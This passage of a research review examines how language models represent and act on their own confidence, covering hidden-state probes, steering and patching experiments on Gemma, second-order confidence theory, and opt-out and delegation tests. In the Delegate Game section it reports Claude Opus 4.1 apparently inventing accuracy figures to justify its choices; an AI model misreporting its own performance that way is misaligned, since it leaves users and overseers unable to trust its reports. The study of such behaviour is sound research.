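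Probes on hidden states have produced much better figures. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes that distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91 to 97% accuracy. A single number in the hidden state could carry most of the signal. Changing a few of these numbers could also make models decline to answer or ask for clarification on questions they had previously answered.

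Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, applied the idea to medical questions. The question "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" leaves out the patient's age, symptoms and medical history, any of which could make the answer dangerous. They had a language model rewrite clear exam questions in vaguer terms and trained a probe to tell the clear versions from the vague ones. Across four models and three test sets, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00. Whenever the probe flagged a question, they substituted the clear original, as if the patient had supplied the missing details. This raised the models' accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

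However, they measured this gain only on vague questions, so a system that always asked for clarification would also have passed. Liu and colleagues also note that the probe measures only how a question is worded, so it can't detect a clearly phrased question that rests on false medical information.

A more serious worry is that the probes may have learned to recognize rewritten text. Staliūnaitė and colleagues warn that probes trained to tell original questions from clarified ones can pick up superficial differences in wording. Their own probes, trained without such pairs, had an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA with Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues reported 91% accuracy with a version of the same model on questions from the same source. The near-perfect scores in the medical test are hard to interpret because a language model wrote all the vague questions and none of the clear ones.

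### Human and network uncertainty about images

Photographs can be ambiguous too, and one way to measure this is to ask people. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) compares human uncertainty with the entropy of image classifiers trained or adjusted in six ways, including deep ensembles. It uses three image collections with labels from several people per image and, in some of the data, people's ratings of their own confidence.

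| Image collection | Highest correlation with human uncertainty | After training on human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-16H (with added noise) | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The correlations for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H were weak but statistically significant, so Mendes and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that there is no correlation. Still, a correlation of 0.35 means that human uncertainty accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the network's uncertainty. The correlations may be weak partly because CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H have only about four to six human judgments per image, too few to measure disagreement precisely.

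They also report no clear pattern by difficulty, but in their figures for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, the correlation was generally lowest, at 0.10 or less, on images that people labelled correctly and the network got wrong. For example, the ordinary network's correlation on CIFAR-10H was 0.21 when both were right, 0.03 when only the people were right, and 0.24 when the people were wrong.

A network's uncertainty shouldn't correlate perfectly with human disagreement. If a photograph shows a cat from behind and the network has learned little about that view, the network should be unsure even if every person can see the cat. Human disagreement mostly measures ambiguity in the picture, so uncertainty that only reproduced it wouldn't reflect gaps in the network's own knowledge. Training on human disagreement makes the network better at predicting which pictures people find confusing, so the improvement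 isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

### What a single number leaves out

Someone who hesitates over a question can usually tell you whether they have forgotten the answer, are choosing among several, or don't understand what you are asking. A confidence of 60% doesn't distinguish these cases. A system that declines to answer whenever confidence is low will therefore refuse to name a desert animal, even though many answers are correct, and will still give a confident date for the wrong series when the question could refer to more than one.

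Ambiguity weakens the case for self-knowledge. Low confidence is good evidence of ignorance only if the question is clear and has one right answer, and in most tests the experimenters chose questions like that. Some of what looks like a model's knowledge of its own limits therefore comes from the design of the test. The model may still represent the reason for its uncertainty in its hidden states, but showing this would require a signal that rises when the model lacks a fact and stays low when the question merely has several right answers.

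## How a language model arrives at the confidence it states

When a chatbot says it is 70% sure, some computation inside the network produced the number, but the reply doesn't show which one. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found that stated confidence is only weakly related to the most obvious candidate, the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. For one model, the two clearly rose together on one set of questions but were almost unrelated on another.

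To explain a model's stated confidence, we need to know when the model works it out and what it reflects. The model might work it out only when asked, by going back over the question and the answer, or it might do so while processing the answer, store the result in its hidden states, and retrieve it on request. The stated confidence could be a readout of the token log-probabilities, as a first-order account implies, or it could come from a partly separate evaluation of the answer, as a second-order account implies.

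In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to settle both questions by changing a model's hidden states while it ran and observing how its stated confidence changed. They mainly studied the company's Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights and 62 layers.

### One question, traced through the network

One of their questions was "What is the name for a hare's nest?" The right answer is "form". The model answers the question in a first run. In a second run, the researchers give it a new prompt with these parts, in this order:

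1. A sentence announcing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier.
2. The question.
3. The answer, "form", followed by a line break.
4. Instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), without explaining the choice.
5. The word "Confidence" and a colon, after which the model names a class.

The line break after the answer is a token, so it has its own hidden state at every layer. Language models move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The hidden state at the line break can therefore reflect the question and the answer, but not the request for a confidence class, which comes later. If that hidden state contains a confidence signal, the model computed the signal before it reached the request.

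The first test was steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to push the output in a chosen direction. Kumaran and colleagues took 50 correct answers, 25 that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". They averaged the hidden states in each group and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a small multiple of this difference during a new question raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting one lowered it. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

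The researchers next used patching, which means damaging a computation and then repairing it at a single point. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions, so the model had no usable answer to judge. Its confidence fell from high to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token brought back none. Restoring the final colon in a late layer brought back nearly all of it, as expected, because the model's output comes directly from that position.

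Kumaran and colleagues swapped hidden states between questions to rule out the possibility that the line break just holds a copy of the answer. Suppose the model is almost certain that the answer to the hare question is "form". Replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a low-confidence question lowers the stated confidence, even though the input still contains the same question and answer. The opposite swap raises low confidence. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between two questions with similar confidence, which measured the disruption caused merely by inserting a hidden state from another question.

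Finally, they traced the route by blocking attention, which stops one position from using information from another. For this test, they gave the model a much shorter prompt, asking for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how often the stated confidence changed.

| Position | Blocked from drawing on | Ratings changed | Layers with most effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colon | Token after the line break (control) | about 10% | none |
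| Final colon | Question and answer | about 10% | none |
| Final colon | Line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break | Answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Information about the answer reaches the line break in the middle layers and moves from there to the final colon some layers later. It doesn't seem to reach the colon directly from the question and answer. This is good evidence that the model had stored the information by the time it reached the request.

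The line break isn't the only route, though. With the original long prompt, stopping every later token from drawing on the line break changed only about 20% of ratings. Stopping every token from drawing on the answer changed 70%, and 40% changed when the line break alone could still draw on the answer. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored signal the dominant pathway but not the only one, though "dominant" may be too strong for the long prompt.

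Their experiment does not establish their further conclusion that the model evaluates its answer automatically while producing it. They intervened in the second run, where the prompt opens by announcing an earlier answer, and that announcement might itself prompt the model to check that answer. In the first run, the instructions about confidence came before the question, so the model had already read them when it answered. Neither run tests what happens when someone asks a question without mentioning confidence or an earlier answer.

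### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues found that token log-probabilities predicted stated confidence poorly, which suggests that stated confidence is not simply a readout of them. They summarized the log-probabilities for each answer in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%.

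The 10% may be somewhat low, because the summaries cover only the tokens the model chose, whereas a first-order account would also include how close the next most likely token was in probability. Some of the variance also comes from inconsistency, since the model's confidence in an answer in the first run explained only 40% of the variance in its confidence in the same answer in the second.

Another reason for caution, from Kim and Kang's *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), is that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. In tests of five open models, they kept each answer and its verbal confidence fixed and changed only the context in which they measured the token probability. This shifted the difference in AUROC between the two kinds of confidence by 0.189, which is more than the difference itself (0.145). Kumaran and colleagues measured log-probabilities in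 only one context, so another might have given a figure other than 10%, though it would have to be very different to account for the other 38%.

They also tested the position just before the answer, whose hidden state produces the answer's first token. On a first-order account, interfering there should change the stated confidence, but steering, patching and averaging out the hidden state had no effect. A probe at this position explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% for a probe with the same settings at the line break.

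Results differ for multiple-choice questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), another paper from the group, found that hidden states just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in Gemma's verbal confidence, while those at the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, explained almost none. This makes sense, because a model that has seen the options can compare them before choosing one.

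The log-probabilities therefore leave much of the variance in stated confidence unexplained. Stated confidence was also worse at separating Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability. Some of the unexplained variance could be bias or noise unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### The second-order model

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results with a theory of human confidence. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) puts the first-order and second-order accounts in mathematical form, using simple choices between two options. Suppose you have to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Let d be 1 if the true direction is right and −1 if it is left. Your evidence, X, equals d plus random noise with standard deviation σ. As in signal detection theory, you answer "right" if X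 is above a cut-off, here 0.

In the first-order model, your confidence comes from the same X:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X| / σ²))

If σ is 1 and X is 0.3, you answer "right" with 65% confidence. If X is −0.3, you answer "left" with the same confidence. A first-order system can be unsure of its answer, but it can never assign it less than a 50% chance of being correct, because evidence favouring the other direction would also have changed the answer.

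The second-order model adds a second piece of evidence, which may be partly correlated with the first. The first determines your answer. Your confidence depends on the second, together with the fact that you gave that answer:

confidence = P(answer is right | second piece of evidence, answer given)

Suppose you answered "right", but the second piece of evidence is −1.5, as noisy as the first and uncorrelated with it. That evidence alone implies a 5% chance that the dots are moving right. But you also know that answers like yours are correct 84% of the time. Combining the two gives a 21% chance that your answer is correct, so you conclude that you probably made a mistake. Fleming and Daw point out that you would make the same calculation about another person's answer.

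Fleming and Daw also describe a model between the first-order and second-order models, the postdecisional model, in which evidence keeps arriving after the decision and confidence depends on the total. It too allows confidence below 50%. Catching your own mistakes is therefore evidence against the simplest first-order model, but it doesn't favour the second-order model over the postdecisional one. Only the second-order model treats your own answer as evidence. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment that fits this idea, in which people's confidence separated their right answers from wrong ones better when they rated it after deciding than before.

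The argument carries over to language models, except that most questions have more than two possible answers. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the answer its token probabilities favour. Suppose it gives 1492 a probability of 30%, 1494 a probability of 25% and spreads the rest over other dates. Read directly as confidence, these numbers give 1492 a 30% chance of being right. The model could therefore correctly report that its answer is probably wrong, although it could not rate 1494 as more likely. So a language model can call its own answer wrong without contradicting the first-order account. The better test is whether its judgements of its answers follow its token probabilities.

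### Which errors the model flags

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, including Daw, ran this test in April 2026 in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed the model each answer again and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, they asked it for the correct answer.

The model got 75.5% of the questions right at the first attempt. It then confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it missed most of its errors. About five out of six of the answers it rejected were wrong.

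The table covers only wrong answers. The first column of figures gives each signal's AUROC for predicting which of them the model will flag. The second covers the 856 wrong answers that the model changed, and shows how well each signal predicts whether the new answer is right.

| Signal | Which errors the model flags | Which changes succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 0.481 | 0.518 |
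| Verbal confidence | 0.737 | 0.524 |
| Hidden state at the line break | 0.958 | 0.614 |

Log-probabilities predict which errors the model will flag no better than chance, while verbal confidence predicts them fairly well. A supplementary analysis in the paper gives slightly different values, 0.530 for log-probabilities and 0.703 for verbal confidence, but supports the same conclusion. This gap is the strongest evidence that stated confidence is not just a readout of token probabilities, because a model that used those probabilities to assess its answers would flag its least probable errors first.

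The 0.958 is less impressive than it looks because it measures how well the hidden state predicts the model's verdict rather than the truth, and the hidden state and the verdict come from the same run. It shows that the model has largely settled on its verdict before it reaches the request to check the answer.

The last column reports a harder test, because a model can suspect an error without being able to fix it. Only the hidden state does better than chance here, and its AUROC of 0.614 is weak. A control that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers reached 0.585 when predicting whether second answers were right, though not necessarily on the same set. The smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did somewhat better, at 0.679.

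The model changed 97% of the errors it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed, and about a third of the changes corrected the error. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the gain to the evaluation at the line break, since the model always chose its most probable token and so couldn't have improved by randomly sampling a better answer. But they had banned reasoning in the first answers, and the second answers often included it, which may explain part of the gain.

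They also showed the model wrong answers written by another model, GPT-4o, for 1,929 of the questions, and labelled each one as a candidate's answer. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. On the same questions, it endorsed 59% of its own errors. Gemma may be biased towards its own answers, but a simpler explanation is that it makes its own errors on questions where it lacks the fact, whereas it could answer most of the questions paired with GPT-4o's wrong answers. For example, someone who knows that a hare's nest is called a form can easily reject "burrow".

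Patching gave a clearer result here than it had for confidence. When the researchers scrambled the answer's tokens, the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the hidden state at the line break in layer 30 brought it back to 0.89. But averaging out that hidden state while leaving everything else intact did no harm. The last token of the answer seems to carry the same information, because averaging out both positions did more damage than averaging out that token alone.

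### What pushes stated confidence up

A model that rates two thirds of its wrong answers as correct is overconfident. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that cause overconfidence. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion weights. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

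Zhao and colleagues started with confident wrong answers. In one example, a model answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. They replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", and measured how much the model's preference for high confidence scores over low ones changed. In some cases the preference fell sharply, even though the new answer was correct. They used these cases to identify which components had been keeping the model's stated confidence high.

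Most of the effect came from a few components in the middle and late layers, acting at the last position before the model states its number. Within each model, largely the same components were involved across three different sets of questions. On two of those sets, the researchers cut the 3,000 most important connections, under 1% of the total, and the preference for high numbers shrank by 74 to 79%.

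Steering just ten components away from high confidence reduced Qwen's expected calibration error on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111, and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. Platt scaling, which only adjusts the numbers after the model has stated them, did better in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues ran. They present steering as evidence about the mechanism, not as the best way to fix calibration. They don't report AUROC, so steering may have lowered confidence for right and wrong answers alike without making the confidence scores better at separating the two.

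Another control replaced the model's wrong answer with other text to test what the circuit responds to. The right answer lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.50 on average, a plausible wrong answer such as "priest" by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase such as "board game" by 8.68. The circuit responded about equally to true and false replacements. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence reflects which answer it gave rather than whether that answer is true.

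This conclusion applies only to the cases the researchers selected, in which the right answer had lowered confidence. In other cases the right answer raised it, and the researchers traced those to a different set of components, with none of the top ten in common. So these small models have some components that respond to a correct answer, and a separate mechanism that favours high numbers for whatever answer they gave first.

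Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found something similar in two slightly larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question, and the model usually gave almost the same confidence to each answer. Some of this is appropriate, since two bad answers deserve equally low confidence. But on TriviaQA, Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.527, close to guessing. Seo and colleagues then used pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question to train the model to give them different confidence, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. On logic puzzles, which were not part of the training, it rose only from 0.509 to 0.578.

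These findings seem to contradict those of Kumaran and colleagues, whose model stored an evaluation of each answer and used it. Model size may explain part of the difference, but test conditions matter too. Kumaran and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, as did Zhao and colleagues. Its calibration error was 0.06 when it chose among verbal classes for TriviaQA questions, and 0.647 when it rated its answers from 0 to 99 on another set of questions.

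Both mechanisms could also operate in the same model. The hidden state at the line break might contain a rough evaluation of the answer, and components in later layers might then raise the stated number. Neither group traced both mechanisms in one model. Kumaran and colleagues say they don't know whether telling a model to sound uncertain would change the stored signal or only the final report.

### Evaluation or a second reading

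These experiments need access to hidden states, so all of them used open models, most with 3 to 27 billion weights. The answers were usually only a few tokens long, and in most experiments the models could not reason before stating their confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues repeated their first study with one reasoning model, the 24-billion-weight Magistral Small. Patching and swapping at the line break worked as before. But averaging out the hidden state there had no effect, probably because the written reasoning also carried the information, mostly towards the end. The model rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little variation to explain. When a model writes several pages before it answers, its stated confidence may depend more on that text than on anything stored at the line break.

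A harder question is whether the model evaluates its answer or just processes it again. At the line break, the whole question and answer are available, and the remaining layers can process them again with the same weights that produced the answer. In Fleming and Daw's terms, this might be postdecisional processing. People may do the same. In their review *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) concluded that confidence and error monitoring both rely on further processing within the systems that made the decision.

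Kumaran and colleagues draw an analogy to memory. Someone who can't recall the word for a hare's nest may still recognize that "burrow" is wrong. They argue that producing an answer is like recall, and that at the line break after the complete answer, the model can do something like recognition. This would explain why stated confidence and token probabilities differ, even if both come from the same stored knowledge. It is a reasonable account of how the model could evaluate an answer partly separately from producing it, but a second reading of the same text would fit most of the results equally well.

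The second-order model is distinctive in predicting that choosing an answer itself affects confidence in it. None of these experiments isolates that effect. The test with GPT-4o's answers changed both the answer and the label saying whose it was. A cleaner test would show a model the same answer twice, labeled once as its own and once as someone else's, and compare the confidence it states each time.

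## Whether models act on their own confidence

A model might store an evaluation of its answer, as Gemma seems to, and use it only to give a confidence score when someone asks for one. That would not satisfy the second of the five claims about self-awareness, which requires the signal to guide behaviour.

Researchers test whether models act on their own confidence by looking at their choices rather than their self-reports. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that self-reports are poor evidence because language models learn from human writing, some of it introspective, and training rewards plausible replies. For example, in one experiment Claude Opus 4.1 could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. On one question it said it should pass because it had got 22% of the earlier questions right. On another it put its score at 64% and decided to answer.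 Nobody had told it its score, and it seems to have made up numbers to suit each decision.

Ackerman also asked models directly how likely they were to get each question right. These ratings mostly followed surface signs of difficulty more closely than the models' choices did, and followed the models' answer probabilities less closely.

### The opt-out test for animals

Psychologists face the same problem with animals, which can't describe their mental states. Their most common solution, according to *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024), is to let the animal decline a difficult but rewarding task and take an easier one or a smaller fixed reward. They infer metacognition if the animal declines mainly on difficult trials and does worse when it can't decline.

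Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), describes the first such study, which J. D. Smith and colleagues published in 1995. A dolphin learned to press a left paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 Hz and a right paddle for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. It made more mistakes as the lower tones got closer to 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after low tones and pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

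The difficult tones were always near 2,100 Hz, so the dolphin's apparent response to uncertainty could have come from learning that tones in that range seldom led to a reward. Hampton calls this a public mechanism, since anyone who heard the tone could have made the same decision. Researchers can test for it by switching to new stimuli, such as pictures, where what an animal has learned about particular tones won't help.

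Response competition is another possible explanation. All three paddles were available at once, so if the dolphin had no strong inclination to press left or right, it might have pressed the third by default. Experimenters can avoid this by offering the choice before or after the test instead of during it. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) report in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that apes and macaques still express doubt accurately under these conditions, though what this shows about their minds is disputed.

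An animal may also decline trials because it is timid. Watson's computer simulation gives each animal two traits, a fixed bias towards attempting or declining tasks and an ability to estimate its chance of success. The bias affects how many trials the animal declines, while the ability to estimate affects which ones. The number of questions a language model declines is therefore weak evidence of metacognition, especially as training can make a model more or less cautious on all questions.

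### Free abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which Kumaran and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, adapts the opt-out test to language models. It has four phases:

1. The models answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to decline. Their confidence is the probability they give to the chosen option, after temperature scaling on a separate set of questions. They also rate each answer in words.
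2. The models see the same questions with a fifth option, which is to decline.
3. The researchers steer one model's hidden states and observe how often it declines.
4. The researchers tell the models to decline whenever their confidence is below a stated threshold.

One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options were Linus Pauling, Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". The researchers measured confidence in the first phase, so the option to decline could not have influenced it.

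The table shows the results when the models could decline to answer. The threshold is the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or decline.

| Model | Accuracy with no opt-out | Questions declined | Accuracy on the rest | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
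| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The accuracies on the remaining questions follow from the shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives higher figures for Gemma (60.5%) and Qwen (73.1%), which don't match those shares.

Kumaran and colleagues tested five models but left one, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions. The exclusion is reasonable, since about 40 refusals give little to analyse, but it means that the results describe only models that declined more often.

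To find out what drove the decisions, the researchers fitted a logistic model:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)))

The difficulty score is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right with the options in different orders, so a higher score means an easier question. If β_C is negative, the model declines less often as its confidence rises. Setting the probability to one half gives the threshold:

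threshold = −(β₀ + β_D · difficulty) / β_C

Gemma's fitted values were β₀ = 2.692, β_C = −5.575 and β_D = −0.837. At the average difficulty score of 0.646, the threshold is (2.692 − 0.541) / 5.575, or 38.6%. The change around this point is gradual. On a question of average difficulty, the formula predicts that Gemma will decline 62% of the time at 30% confidence, 35% at 50% and 9% at 80%.

GPT-4o's threshold of 77% is doubtful. The paper's coefficients for confidence alone imply a threshold of 56%, and adding difficulty as a predictor hardly improved the fit. A fitted threshold also doesn't show that a model compares its confidence with a stored cut-off, because the rate of declining must cross 50% somewhere for any model that mostly declines at low confidence and mostly answers at high confidence.

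The models might instead have responded to the questions themselves, as the dolphin might have responded to the tones. The researchers therefore compared confidence with three other predictors of abstention: the difficulty score, how closely the question matched text from Wikipedia, and ten numbers summarizing its topic and wording. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a formula that always predicts the average abstention rate and 1 for a perfect one. For GPT-4o, confidence alone scored 0.106, and none of the others scored above 0.019. All four together scored 0.139.

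Confidence was clearly the best of these predictors, but much about GPT-4o's decisions remained unexplained. Kumaran and colleagues go too far when they say they ruled out the alternatives. The ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the summaries of the questions, and the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions. For Gemma, difficulty also still had a clear effect after they accounted for confidence.

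Response competition is harder to exclude, because the models chose among the four answers and declining all at once. Suppose the network always gives declining a score of 2. If one of the four answers scores higher, the model gives that answer, and otherwise it declines. It will decline more often when it is less confident, even though no separate step assesses its confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after they accounted for the probability of the chosen answer. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43). They argue that a partly separate evaluation of the answer therefore contributes to the decision. However, verbal confidence predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the answer probabilities. If the models did use this evaluation, it would have helped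 them little in choosing which questions to decline.

Something besides confidence also affects the decision to decline. The researchers recorded Gemma's hidden states in the first phase, just before it answered. After they removed what both kinds of confidence could explain, the hidden states still predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers don't know what this extra information is.

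The researchers told the models to decline a question if no answer was clearly correct. They also said that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model could follow these instructions by judging the options, without considering what it knew.

### Steering Gemma's decisions

These are all correlations, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened in Gemma's hidden states. They built a steering vector as in their work on verbal confidence, using 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. Gemma strongly favored its answer over declining on 25 of them and weakly favored it on the other 25. The researchers applied the vector in both directions to 500 other questions.

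Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These figures are averages over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as it declined fewer.

Steering can change how often a model abstains by changing its confidence in its answer or by changing its policy, meaning how readily it declines at a given level of confidence. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect passes through each. Kumaran and colleagues attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in policy. The share attributed to confidence was 71% after they controlled for difficulty.

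This split is less informative than it looks, because the measure of confidence includes the probability of declining:

change in confidence = change in the best answer's probability − change in the probability of declining

Gemma declines when declining has a higher probability than any answer, so this measure nearly restates the decision it is supposed to explain. Suppose Gemma gives its top answer 40%, the other three answers 10% each and declining 30%. If steering makes declining twice as likely relative to every answer and changes nothing else, the top answer falls to 31%, the other answers fall to about 8% each, and declining rises to 46%. The measure shows a 25-point loss of confidence, even though the top answer is still four times as likely as each of the other answers.

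The steering vector has the same flaw, since the researchers chose its questions by comparing the best answer with declining. They argue that a vector should come from the setting where it will be used, which is common practice. But a vector made this way may partly represent a readiness to decline. The experiment shows that hidden states in Gemma's middle layers influence whether it declines, but it doesn't clearly show that the researchers changed its confidence. Taking the vector from the first phase, when declining wasn't an option, would be a better test.

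### Instructed thresholds

In the last phase, the researchers told the models to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be right and to decline if the estimate was below a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. For GPT-4o, a formula that predicted its decisions from the threshold alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding first-phase confidence raised it to 0.241. So GPT-4o's decisions reflected both the instruction and its confidence.

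A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to declining when the threshold passed its own confidence. The researchers estimated the actual switching point as:

switching threshold = shift + scale × confidence

A perfect model has a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. GPT-4o had a shift of −97.6 and a scale of 1.80, so at 80% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold was only 46%.

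| Model | Scale | Switching threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rule-follower | 1 | 80% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |

The switch from answering to declining was also gradual. GPT-4o's fitted curve implies that, at 80% confidence, the model would decline about 18% of the time with a threshold of 0% and still answer about 15% of the time with a threshold of 100%. DeepSeek switched closest to the right point, but even more gradually.

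Gemma barely responded to the first version of the instructions, declining fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and for the main experiment they used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 paraphrases produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording. But the capacity isn't very dependable, since rephrasing the instructions can make it appear or disappear.

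Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instructions changed the policy and left the underlying confidence essentially unchanged. Their main analysis can't establish this, because it uses confidence measured in the first phase, before the models saw any threshold. When they measured the answer probabilities again with the threshold in the prompt, the probabilities already reflected the instruction.

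### The Delegate Game

Ackerman designed two games to make surface cues and learned self-descriptions less useful. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions with its own answers and a record of which ones its teammate got right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. A model that senses its own uncertainty should pass the questions it would get wrong to the teammate and answer the rest.

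The teammate is fictional, and the experimenter sets its accuracy. Its successes and failures show the model a different pattern of question difficulty than the one it learned in training, which might make it rely less on what it learned.

Ackerman tested 17 models on graduate-level science questions and questions about obscure facts, with each set in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. The models had answered all the questions beforehand, so Ackerman could compare each decision with whether the model had been right. Ackerman controlled for surface difficulty using each question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, and controlled for that estimate.

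The remaining correlation between having been right and choosing to answer was at most 0.3. Many models had a correlation reliably above zero on at least one set of questions, but few did on all four. Newer models generally did better.

This test is demanding because a model may guess correctly on a question it was very unsure about, and passing on that question would still count against it. For the models that return token probabilities, Ackerman therefore also compared decisions with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions. This comparison shows whether the model acts on its uncertainty, even if that uncertainty predicts its errors poorly. The best model's correlation was nearly 0.5, even after controlling for surface cues.

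Surface cues nevertheless had a strong influence, often at least as strong as that of the model's own uncertainty. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted passing were misleading. For instance, several models passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. These models may have acted on the common belief that exact numbers are hard to remember, rather than on any signal about themselves.

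Training also seems to have affected the results. Some models were reluctant to pass a question to their teammate even when the record showed that the teammate had 100% accuracy. OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering, GPT-5 most of all. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same games, found the opposite bias in Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which passed too often. The general pattern was the same when models had no teammate and could skip questions instead, so misjudging the teammate probably wasn't the cause. A strong bias leaves little room for confidence to affect the decision, so GPT-5 may have a better internal signal than its low score suggests.

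Response competition could also explain some of the results. Passing and answering were alternative outputs to the same prompt, so a model might have passed just because no answer stood out. As a control, Ackerman had selected models first choose only whether to answer or pass, then showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The correlation with entropy weakened but generally remained. This is probably the best evidence that the models were doing more than passing when no answer stood out. The abstention study had no such control.

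### The Second Chance Game

The Second Chance Game tests a related ability, whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question it has answered before, without its earlier answer. Ackerman tells it that its answer was wrong, sometimes falsely, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would say and give a different answer.

A change of wording alone can alter a model's answer, so Ackerman also ran a version with a neutral message saying that the response had been "lost in transmission". The score is:

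score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game, its score is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5. Picking at random among four options would change the answer 75% of the time, and every model fell well short of that.

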